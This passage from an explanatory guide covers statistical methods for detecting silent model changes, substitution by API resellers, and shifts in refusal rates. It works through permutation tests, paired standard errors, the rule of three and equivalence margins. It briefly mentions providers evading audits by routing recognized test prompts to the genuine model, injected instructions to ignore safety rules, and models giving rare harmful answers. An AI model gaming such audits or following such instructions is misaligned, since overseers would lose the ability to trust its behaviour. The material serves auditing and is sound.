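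This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot check most of it, including the statement that the company never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The faults it admits are more credible than that statement, because they were embarrassing and the report describes them in checkable technical detail.

### How two users can truthfully disagree

If requests are independent and 0.8% of them hit the fault, the chance that 100 in a row are all fine is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. A user who sends 100 requests has about a 55% chance of encountering the fault at least once. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, a user who sends ten requests has an 83% chance.

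But the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and tended to keep a user on the same server. The table assumes that 1,000 users send 100 requests each and that 800 of the 100,000 answers are faulty. It compares independent routing with the extreme case in which every user stays on one server.

| | Independent requests | Completely sticky routing |
|---|---|---|
| Users who meet the fault | About 552 | 8 |
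| Users with five or more faulty answers | About 1 | 8 |
| Faulty answers for a typical affected user | 1 or 2 | 100 |

If each request is routed independently, most users have much the same experience, and hardly anyone gets enough bad answers to be sure something is wrong. With completely sticky routing, eight people find the product unusable while 992 see nothing wrong, and both groups are telling the truth.

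The actual routing fell between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and some had many.

A hundred questions in one session may provide little more evidence than one, since they may all reach the same server. A confidence interval, the range of rates that fits the data, will be much too narrow if the calculation treats them as a hundred independent observations. Testers can address this by spreading the questions over new sessions, several accounts and different times of day, but rare faults are still easy to miss. If routing is completely sticky and a fault affects 0.8% of accounts, a sample of ten accounts has less than an 8% chance of including an affected one.

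### Testing for an unannounced change

Users also suspect providers of changing models without telling anyone, and resellers of serving a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Unannounced changes do happen. In 2025, Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt on three occasions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

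The statistical tests for such changes all begin with a null hypothesis, the assumption that the same system produced both sets of answers. They then follow the same steps:

1. Choose prompts and settings, and keep them fixed.
2. Collect two samples of answers, for example from August and October, or from the developer and a reseller.
3. Calculate a distance, a single number for how much the samples differ.
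4. Work out what distances chance would produce if the null hypothesis were true.
5. Reject the null hypothesis only if the observed distance is larger than nearly all of those.

Suppose a tester asks a model to choose red or blue, 20 times in August and 20 times in October. It chooses red 14 times in August and 6 times in October, a difference of 40 percentage points. To find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, the tester writes the 40 answers on cards, shuffles them, deals two piles of 20 and compares the share of red in each. Repeating this many times is called a permutation test. About 2.6% of deals give a difference of 40 points or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model had chosen red 12 times in August and 8 times in October, about 34% of deals would have given at least as large a difference, and the tester would have learned almost nothing.

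#### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this reasoning to free text in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their test compares two answers character by character and counts the positions where they differ. The fewer the differences, the higher the similarity k. If x and x′ are answers from one sample, and y and y′ from the other, then

> distance² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

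When both samples come from the same system, answers are as similar across samples as within them, so the result is close to zero. When the systems differ, answers are less similar across samples, so the last average is too small to cancel the others.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to commercial models. One service claimed to offer GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but its answers to questions from two benchmarks differed from those of the official API. Passing the test would not have proved that the service used the advertised models, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

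Comparing answers character by character can raise a false alarm over a small formatting difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gao and colleagues' test raised the alarm in every trial on a small Mistral model on Hugging Face's service. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

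#### Ranking an answer against a trusted copy

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that a missing space doesn't affect. The tester has to run a trusted copy of the model, so the test works only for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tester sends each of 100 ordinary prompts once to the API and 100 times to the copy.

The tester then scores how unusual each answer is. At each token, the copy lists the possible tokens in order of probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the position of the token in the answer. The tester ranks the API's answer by score among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If the API serves the same model, all ranks are equally likely, so about a tenth of the API's answers should fall in each tenth of the range. A different model's answers will tend to cluster in one part of the range. A standard formula measures how uneven the ranks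 are.

The researchers simulated a provider that secretly replaced some answers, and averaged the test's detection rate over every possible share of replaced answers. The averages were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64 for three small models whose numbers the provider had cut to 4 bits to save money, a process called quantization. For 8-bit versions, they were 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13. A test that allows 5% false alarms will score about 0.05 even if it can't detect replacements, so this one mostly missed the 8-bit quantization. It did much better against hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, averaging between 0.86 and 0.90.

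#### Using the probabilities

Some APIs can return the log probabilities of the leading candidates for each token, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them. These numbers carry much more information than the token alone, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used them to make testing very cheap. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this to build up two samples. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of candidate i in the two samples, and n is the number of candidates, the distance is

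> S = (|ā₁ − b̄₁| + |ā₂ − b̄₂| + … + |āₙ − b̄ₙ|) / n

The averages are necessary because rounding makes the values vary slightly between identical requests. As with the cards, a permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

The researchers tried the method on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. Some changes were as small as one extra step of training on a single conversation. They scored each test by the chance that it gives an altered model a larger distance than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the test of Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

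Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter supplied log probabilities. A provider can also disrupt the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so the one-token request no longer worked there.

#### Looking for ties

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model without using log probabilities. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, rounding decides the tie, so the same prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then only one of the two tokens appears.

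To find these prompts, the tester sends many random one-token inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 services. They sampled each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference and three times in each later check.

Three answers to one prompt would cause many false alarms, because two tokens that are still evenly tied have a 25% chance, or 2 × (½)³, of producing the same token three times in a row. The researchers therefore average over five prompts. When they monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days, they also counted a change only if it separated two stable stretches of at least four days each.

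They found eight such changes. A public record confirms one of them, in which Together AI began on 29 January to redirect requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Anyone who relied on the name in the request would have thought they were still using the old model.

### Four months of monitoring

In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues also applied the log-probability method to real services. For more than four months, they sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints (each being one model as served by one provider) from 10 providers, and collected over 1.7 million responses.

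Such frequent checks require a strict rule for flagging a change. The researchers tracked the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. If they had flagged every result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, they would have had nearly 19,000 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Instead, they compared each run of 24 samples with the next and flagged a change only if the distance between the two runs was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. The standard deviation measures how much the distance usually varies.

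The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, 34 of them on open-weight models. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower. The researchers could not confirm the changes because they had no independent record to check them against. They asked several providers about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

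The published weights of an open-weight model stay as they are, so the number 34 doesn't mean that these models are unstable. But a company can change how it runs them, and many companies run the same models with different software and hardware. Open-weight models also made up much of the sample, with only 33 of the 189 endpoints coming from OpenAI and xAI. Those 33 did change less often, with no changes at OpenAI and one at xAI over a combined 9.7 years of observation. But the method works only where the API supplies log probabilities, so the study could not cover many of the best-known closed models.

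### False alarms from honest differences

A significant result means the two samples probably came from systems that behave differently, but it does not show that anyone has swapped the model. Providers choose their own default temperatures, system prompts and chips, and may add penalties that reduce repetition. A test that compares a provider with one exact reference setup can flag a difference in any of these as substitution.

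*API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint by Mei, Tian and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by changing the null hypothesis. The new one is that the provider serves the advertised model under any one of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The tester measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from a trusted copy of the model. A different temperature makes all the answers a little more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising, which probably came from another model. The test flags the provider only if there are more of these than any legitimate configuration would normally produce.

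Across 26 apparently honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a simulated provider secretly replaced 10% of answers, the test detected this with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With the same allowance for honest variation, the older tests by Gao et al. and Zhu et al. detected none of this substitution. The company ran these comparisons itself, using its own adaptations of the older tests.

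The test's results depend heavily on which configurations are listed as legitimate. On its own service, the developer of Qwen3.8-27B applies a presence penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. When the researchers removed all penalties from the list, the test flagged the developer's service as running a substitute model in up to 27% of trials. With the full list, the test still flagged one provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones.

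Testers who can't download the model can compare a reseller with the developer's official API. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, using questions like the red-or-blue example, because models asked to pick at random differ in how often they give each answer. They ask five questions 50 times each and compare the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. One check costs between $0.003 and $0.048, and the method clearly told the two models apart in nearly all of the 240 pairings of 16 models. But it could also reject the correct model if the settings had changed, and the researchers note that their test cannot distinguish a substitute model from a hidden tool or other software.

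False alarms also become more likely when many people run tests. If 200 users each run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on an unchanged model, about ten will get a significant result, and those ten are the most likely to post about it. A second test on new answers would rule out most of these false alarms.

A system can pass a test even when something is wrong. On average, between one and two of every 200 requests to Sonnet 4 were misrouted in early August 2025. The *API-TAIL* test flags a problem only when more than five to eight of 200 answers are very surprising, so it would almost certainly have missed a fault that small. Providers can also cheat by recognizing test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts partly for this reason.

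### Why a change is not a decline

All of these tests measure how much two sets of answers differ, so they cannot show whether a model has improved or got worse. The most sensitive tests use prompts such as the letter "x", to which no answer is better than another.

To fix the token-selection fault, for example, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and warned that this might slightly change which tokens are available to the model. A sensitive enough test running through that period could have detected a change when the fault appeared and another when engineers fixed it, and the two changes might have looked alike.

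The size of the distance doesn't measure harm either. In the test of the Mistral model, a missing space that few readers would have noticed produced the largest possible alarm. Adding a short instruction to the system prompt not to state doses might barely change the model's reply to "x", but it would matter very much to the nurse.

She and her colleague are arguing about refusals, so a test for a changed model can't settle their dispute. But if they had been running one since August and it had raised an alarm in early September, they would know which dates to compare and what to ask the company. They would still have to put the dose questions to the app and count the answers that give no dose.

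## Running a controlled comparison

The nurse can't run a controlled comparison between the August and October versions of her app, because only the October one is still available to test. A business that uses the API often has a better chance of testing both old and new versions, since the provider may keep an older dated version available alongside the new one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

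Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a medicines helpline on version A of a model. Its staff have heard that version B refuses more questions, and they want to check whether that is true before they switch.

### Choosing the prompts

The claim is about questions that customers send, so the staff should draw a random sample of those questions from the helpline's records and remove private details. Questions the staff wrote themselves would probably be tidy, complete sentences about whichever medicines came to mind.

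*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that nobody sees in full. The error bars then describe how much the result might have differed with another draw. They don't cover kinds of questions that the sample left out, so a test with only English questions doesn't support claims about Spanish ones.

Some claims are about how the same model responds to a particular feature of the prompt. To test whether the helpline withholds doses from people who don't mention a medical job, the staff can write counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in that feature. One prompt in a pair might begin "I'm a nurse". But this also makes the prompt longer and more personal, so a third version that begins "I'm a teacher" helps to separate the effect of mentioning a medical job from the effect of adding any sentence.

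### How much the wording matters

Testers who write their own questions should also write several versions of each, because models can react strongly to changes in wording that a person would ignore. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures the novelty of models' outputs, tested six wordings of its prompt. Mistral Large 4's scores shifted the most from the original wording. It averaged 5.16 with that wording and 5.27, 6.27, 7.40, 7.67 and 7.97 with the other five. Two testers who each used only one wording could have reported 5.2 and 8.0 for the same model.

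Repeating a prompt doesn't show whether a similar prompt would give different results. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from experimental data. Two similar prompts led to different selections, even when each prompt gave very stable results from run to run. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference in selections may have been reasonable.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a rare harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

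*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) collects older measurements that are just as striking, including a gap of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompt formats with the same meaning, and a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. It also includes an experiment with 20 models and 39 tasks in which rewording the prompts changed which models performed best. Most of these results are from 2024 and concern models that few people still use, so the 2026 figures are a better guide to the size of the problem today.

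In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes a carefully designed test of whether extra training had changed how models behave. He wrote 60 questions about self-interest and accepting human oversight, and worded each in six ways. Someone who doesn't know what result the tester expects should check that all six wordings of a question mean the same thing. The pharmacy's staff need paraphrases less, because their customers have already worded the questions in hundreds of ways.

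### Asking and scoring

Both versions get every prompt. The program should send the requests to both versions in a single random order, each in a new session. If all the requests to A went out on Monday and all those to B on Tuesday, a server fault on Tuesday would look like a difference between the versions.

Sending each prompt several times is worthwhile because a single answer may not be typical. The temperature should match the helpline's. Setting it to 0 makes repeats agree more often, but Miller gives an example in which this triples the variance between questions.

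Every answer needs a label that links it to its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on the limits of extended reasoning, had 5,000 results for each condition but no record of which results came from the same problem, so the researchers could not run the more sensitive tests described below, even though these would have required no further requests to a model.

Before anyone scores the answers, a colleague should shuffle them and remove the version names. Otherwise a scorer who expects B to be worse may count a borderline answer as a refusal when it comes from B but not when it comes from A. Other scoring mistakes need separate checks.

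### Working out the difference

Suppose the staff used 400 prompts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, scored one answer to each from each version.

| | B answers | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers | 272 | 48 | 320 |
| A refuses | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

Version A refused 80 prompts (20%) and version B refused 104 (26%), a difference of 6 percentage points. The staff now need to know how much of that difference could be due to chance.

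The standard error measures how far the result would typically land from the true value because of chance. To calculate it, they give each prompt a score of +1 if only B refused, −1 if only A refused, and 0 if both versions did the same. The scores add up to 48 − 24 = 24, and their squares add up to 48 + 24 = 72. Then

> difference = 24 / 400 = 0.06
>
> standard error = √(72 − 24²/400) / 400 = 8.4 / 400 = 0.021

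The term 24²/400 is there because the standard error depends on how much the scores vary around their average, which is slightly above zero.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so here it runs from 1.9 to 10.1 points. If the staff repeated the whole exercise many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so the two versions are unlikely to refuse equally often, but the true rise could be under 2 points or as high as 10.

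This calculation is paired, because it compares the two versions prompt by prompt. Somebody who had only the totals would have to treat the samples as unrelated:

> standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80/400 + 0.26 × 0.74/400) = 0.030

The interval would then run from 0.2 to 11.8 points. Pairing narrows it because some prompts, such as questions about overdoses, tend to make both versions refuse. Without pairing, one version's sample may contain more of these prompts than the other's, which adds noise. Giving both versions the same prompts cancels most of that noise.

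Another test uses only the 72 prompts on which the versions differed. If A and B were equally likely to refuse, each of these would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 48 to 24 would happen only about 0.6% of the time. This is the exact form of McNemar's test (1947). In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a one-sided version for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it perform worse.

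The 72 changes alone are not evidence about B. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model at temperature 0, 1.3% of its scores changed, and with different hardware or software up to 2.8% did. At a normal temperature, many more would. The changes matter if they go mostly in one direction. The staff can check their setup with a null test, comparing version A with itself. Kaplan did this with two samples from the same model and got a difference of zero, as expected. If the test shows a clear difference, something is wrong with the procedure.

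### Why repeats are not new prompts

If the staff send each prompt ten times to each version, they will have 4,000 answers per version but still only 400 prompts. Ten answers to a question about ibuprofen don't show how a version would answer one about insulin. If a version always answered a given prompt the same way, the repeats would add no information, and anyone who counted the answers as 4,000 separate observations would get an interval about a third of the correct width.

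Miller separates two sources of variance. If n is the number of prompts and K the number of answers to each, then

> variance of the average = (variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n

More repeats shrink only the second term in the brackets. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. New prompts shrink both terms, so when they are available, adding them is better than repeating old ones.

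Repeats can still be very useful when prompts are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, in paired comparisons, variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect differences as small as about 11 points. Pairing or averaging over repeats alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

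To account for repeated answers to the same prompt, the staff should average the ten answers to each prompt into one refusal rate for A and one for B, then subtract one rate from the other. They should calculate the standard error from the resulting 400 differences.

Reworded prompts need the same care, as do several questions about one leaflet or from one customer. Statisticians call such a group a cluster, and the standard error should treat the cluster as the unit. If d is the difference for one prompt and d̄ is the average over all n prompts, Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

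> standard error = √(sum over clusters of (sum of d − d̄ within the cluster)²) / n

The formula sums the deviations within each cluster, then squares each sum. When prompts in a cluster produce similar results, their deviations add together instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. Suppose the 400 prompts were 100 questions in four wordings, and the wording never affected the result. The standard error would double to 4.2 points and the interval would run from −2.2 to 14.2, so the staff could no longer say that B refuses more.

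Real corrections can be even larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

The formula needs a reasonable number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and that test sets often draw on only two to ten sources. If all 400 questions came from four of the pharmacy's branches, the staff would learn little about the rest of the chain.

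A tester who uses only one wording has, in effect, a single cluster, and no formula can show how much the choice of wording mattered. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied evaluations in which a language model, called the judge, scores answers. In his two main examples, standard errors that ignored prompt phrasing and the choice of judge were 53% to 70% too small. Collecting more data with the same wording and judge makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a value that is right only for that wording and judge.

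### How many prompts a test needs

Before running the test, the staff should decide on the smallest difference they care about, δ, and work out how many prompts they need to detect it. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that a true difference of that size would give a significant result four times out of five. With one answer per prompt, the formula is

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / δ²

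The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The variance has to come from a small trial run or an earlier test. If 18% of prompts change between versions, as in the example, the variance is 0.18 − δ², which gives the following numbers.

| Smallest difference to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 6 points | about 385 |
| 3 points | about 1,560 |
| 1 point | about 14,100 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. In Miller's own example, which assumes less variance, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

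A test can detect a smaller difference when fewer prompts change score. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions to detect a drop of only 0.3 points in a compressed model, which was possible partly because only 4% of the scores had changed.

The nurse is looking for a rise of 20 points, so she needs far fewer questions. If 30% of them got a different treatment in October, about 50 would be enough. She can repeat each question in October to get a steadier rate, but she has only one answer to each from August.

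With samples this small, the usual confidence interval for a single rate is unreliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many tests with known true values. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. If an app refuses none of 20 questions, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the app never refuses.

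Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian one. If a model refuses none of 20 questions, both give an upper limit of about 16%. If the nurse reports 13 refusals in 40 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 20% to 48%.

### When a test finds no cases

Companies sometimes say that a model never does something because it didn't do it in testing. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no cases is still reasonably compatible with any rate up to about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three.

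If 3,000 trials produce no cases, the upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.1%. The table shows how many cases a day such bounds would allow if a service handled 100 million conversations of the kind tested each day.

| Trials with no cases | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases a day that this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 570,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 140,000 |
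| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

These are upper limits. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show whether it is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts that researchers use to provoke harmful answers, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts has a 73% chance of giving none on one well-known set of 313 prompts.

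The bound also assumes that the test would have caught a case if there had been one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says that when someone claims a drug had no serious side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out in a discussion of drug trials. If only 300 of the 3,000 trials of the model were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish is 1%.

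Repeating prompts is also no substitute for testing more of them here. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test in which 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures in three attempts, while several prompts failed all three times. When failures are concentrated like this, a tester who sends 100 prompts 30 times each may never use a prompt that causes failures, so 3,000 answers without a failure don't justify an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate.

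### Estimating what is too rare to see

Researchers have several ways to estimate rates too low for ordinary testing. A prompt can have a small chance of producing a behaviour even if it has never done so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that chance, p, for each of several hundred prompts and look at the ten highest values. On the scale −log(−log p), the highest values rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the researchers extend the line to estimate the highest values for a much larger number of prompts.

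In a test that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million, but not to support an exact claim. The forecasts also rely on a line fitted to ten points, which depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample, and they assume that people will keep asking the same kinds of question.

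Angell and colleagues instead estimate the chance that a single prompt will produce a harmful answer. They alter the model internally so that it gives harmful answers often, and then correct for the alteration. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times more likely than the original to give a certain answer, they count that answer as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

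They also showed that relying on one answer per prompt can be misleading. When they sent Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests once each at temperature 0, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sent each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models.

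Some rare events consist of several steps. For example, an AI agent might find a password, use it and then delete a file. If each step has a 1 in 20 chance of happening once the agent reaches that stage, the whole sequence happens about once in 8,000 runs. A tester who can start the agent at each stage needs only a few hundred runs per stage to estimate the three probabilities, and can then multiply them to get the probability of the whole sequence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this idea to physics in 1951 and applies it to AI agents.

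### Testing a claim that nothing changed

To support a claim that nothing has changed between two versions of a model, a company has to show that any difference is too small to matter. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough test will find none between almost any two systems.

A team testing whether two versions are equivalent first chooses a margin, which is the largest difference it would treat as unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise larger than the margin and one to rule out a fall that large. In practice, the team checks that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The pharmacy's interval runs from 2.5 to 9.5 points, so the two versions count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 5.

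So the same data can show both that B refuses more often and that the rise is smaller than 10 points. For example, four models scored significantly differently on the English and Korean puzzles in *NOLLI* (2026), but the differences were at most 4.8 points, which is within the 10-point margin.

The tester should state the reason for the margin before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. The pharmacy might set its margin at the number of extra refused customers its pharmacists could answer by phone.

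Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of them had stated a margin in advance. He also gives the number of questions such a claim needs if the two versions really are equal:

> n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of questions on which the versions differ / margin²

If the outcome changes on 18% of its prompts, the pharmacy needs about 2,800 prompts to show that the two refusal rates are within 2 points of each other. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. With that many changed answers, he would have needed 2,730 questions to show that the scores were within 2 points.

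Equal total scores can hide a lot of change. Of the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public records, 145 had equal scores, but in 128 of those the two versions got different sets of questions right. A customer who now gets a refusal instead of an answer is worse off, even if another customer has had the opposite experience.

A claim of no change also holds only for the settings the tester tried. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, which was the default, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

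### How comparisons go wrong

People often test a new version on prompts that have already caused trouble, but the result can depend on which version had the trouble. Suppose a customer saves the 104 prompts that version B refused and tries them on version A. Version A answers 48 of them (46%), and the customer concludes that A is much more willing to help. Another customer saves the 80 prompts that A refused and tries them on B. Version B answers 24 of them (30%), and this customer concludes that B is more willing. Both customers' figures are accurate and come from the table above, but each customer used only prompts that one version had already refused, so the other version was bound to look at least as willing.

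It is sometimes reasonable to select prompts whose results are likely to change. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, because they cost money and don't help show whether it has got worse. They could remove almost half of one benchmark this way. But the difference on the remaining questions is then larger than users will notice. If the pharmacy had kept only the 72 prompts whose results changed, the rise in refusals would have been 33 points instead of 6.

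Results are also misleading when testers make many comparisons and report only one. If the staff divided their questions into 20 topics and tested each separately at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the two versions were identical (1 − 0.95²⁰). Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the strongest of the 20 results to have a probability under 0.05/20, or 0.25%, the next to be under 0.05/19, and so on. The pharmacy's overall result, with a probability of about 0.6%, is convincing as the only planned comparison but would not pass this test as the best of 20. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every comparison a user runs.

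Looking at many topics is fine, because a change may affect only one of them. In a trial run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour, and two shifted clearly while the overall score stayed the same. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results. The pharmacy could do the same with a topic that looks suspicious, by drawing a new sample of questions about it.

The last common mistake is to ask questions in a format that nobody uses. Testers like forced-choice questions, which make the model pick one option or reply with a single word, because the answers are easy to count. But the format can create the behaviour. Kaplan describes another researcher's experiment in which models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers twice as often when the prompt asked for structured data. Convovo's instruction to name a candidate without hedging had a similar effect,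 since the ChatGPT app declined to choose when asked directly.

Forced-choice questions are an easy way to check whether two versions differ at all. To find out how often the model will refuse customers, the pharmacy's staff have to send the questions as customers type them, with the helpline's instructions in place and no limit on the length of the answers.

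## Scoring the answers

The pharmacy's staff now have to decide which of the 800 answers are refusals. Some state a dose, some decline, and many do something in between. The two versions' refusal rates may differ by only a few percentage points, so a loose definition of refusal could suggest a difference that isn't there or hide a real one.

### Turning a disputed word into a rule

A scoring rule should be clear enough that a stranger applying it would choose the same label as the person who wrote it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives a rule for refusals. An answer is a refusal if the assistant declines, openly or implicitly, to carry out the central request. It is not a refusal if the assistant attempts the request, even with warnings, or reports that the request is impossible.

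People apply such rules easily to clear cases but disagree on the rest. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators disagreed about answers that asked for clarification, or that stated a limitation and then offered some help. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 95.8% of answers overall but on only 48.6% of partial refusals. Because 86% of the answers were plain refusals, the disagreement over partial refusals barely lowers the overall figure.

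The rule therefore needs examples at the boundary. The pharmacy could adopt the nurse's rule, under which an answer that states no dose or range of doses is a refusal, and add these:

| Answer to a question about an adult dose | Label |
|---|---|
| "One or two tablets, but ask a pharmacist if you take anything else" | Not a refusal |
| "The leaflet in the packet gives the dose" | Refusal |
| Gives only the most that an adult may take in a day | Partial |
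| Asks about other medicines before giving a dose | Partial |
| Says correctly that no medicine of that name exists | Not a refusal |

The staff could reasonably decide some of these differently, as long as they do so before seeing the counts for each version. They can then report the refusal rate twice, once counting partial answers as refusals and once not. If version B refuses more than A under one definition and less under the other, they should tell readers that the result depends on the definition.

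Flattery is harder to define because people use the word for several kinds of behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a false claim from praising the user. It scores agreement only when the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question, because otherwise the model may not know the answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire developed from people's ratings of conversations, has three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People seemed to like excitement and dislike obsequiousness, so a single flattery score would hide that difference.

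Empathy is a common borderline case. *SyPS* (2026) doesn't count it as flattery unless the answer also endorses the user's framing or conclusion. If a user writes that they want to quit their job, "That sounds exhausting" is fine under this rule, but "You're right to quit" counts as flattery.

### Checking that people agree

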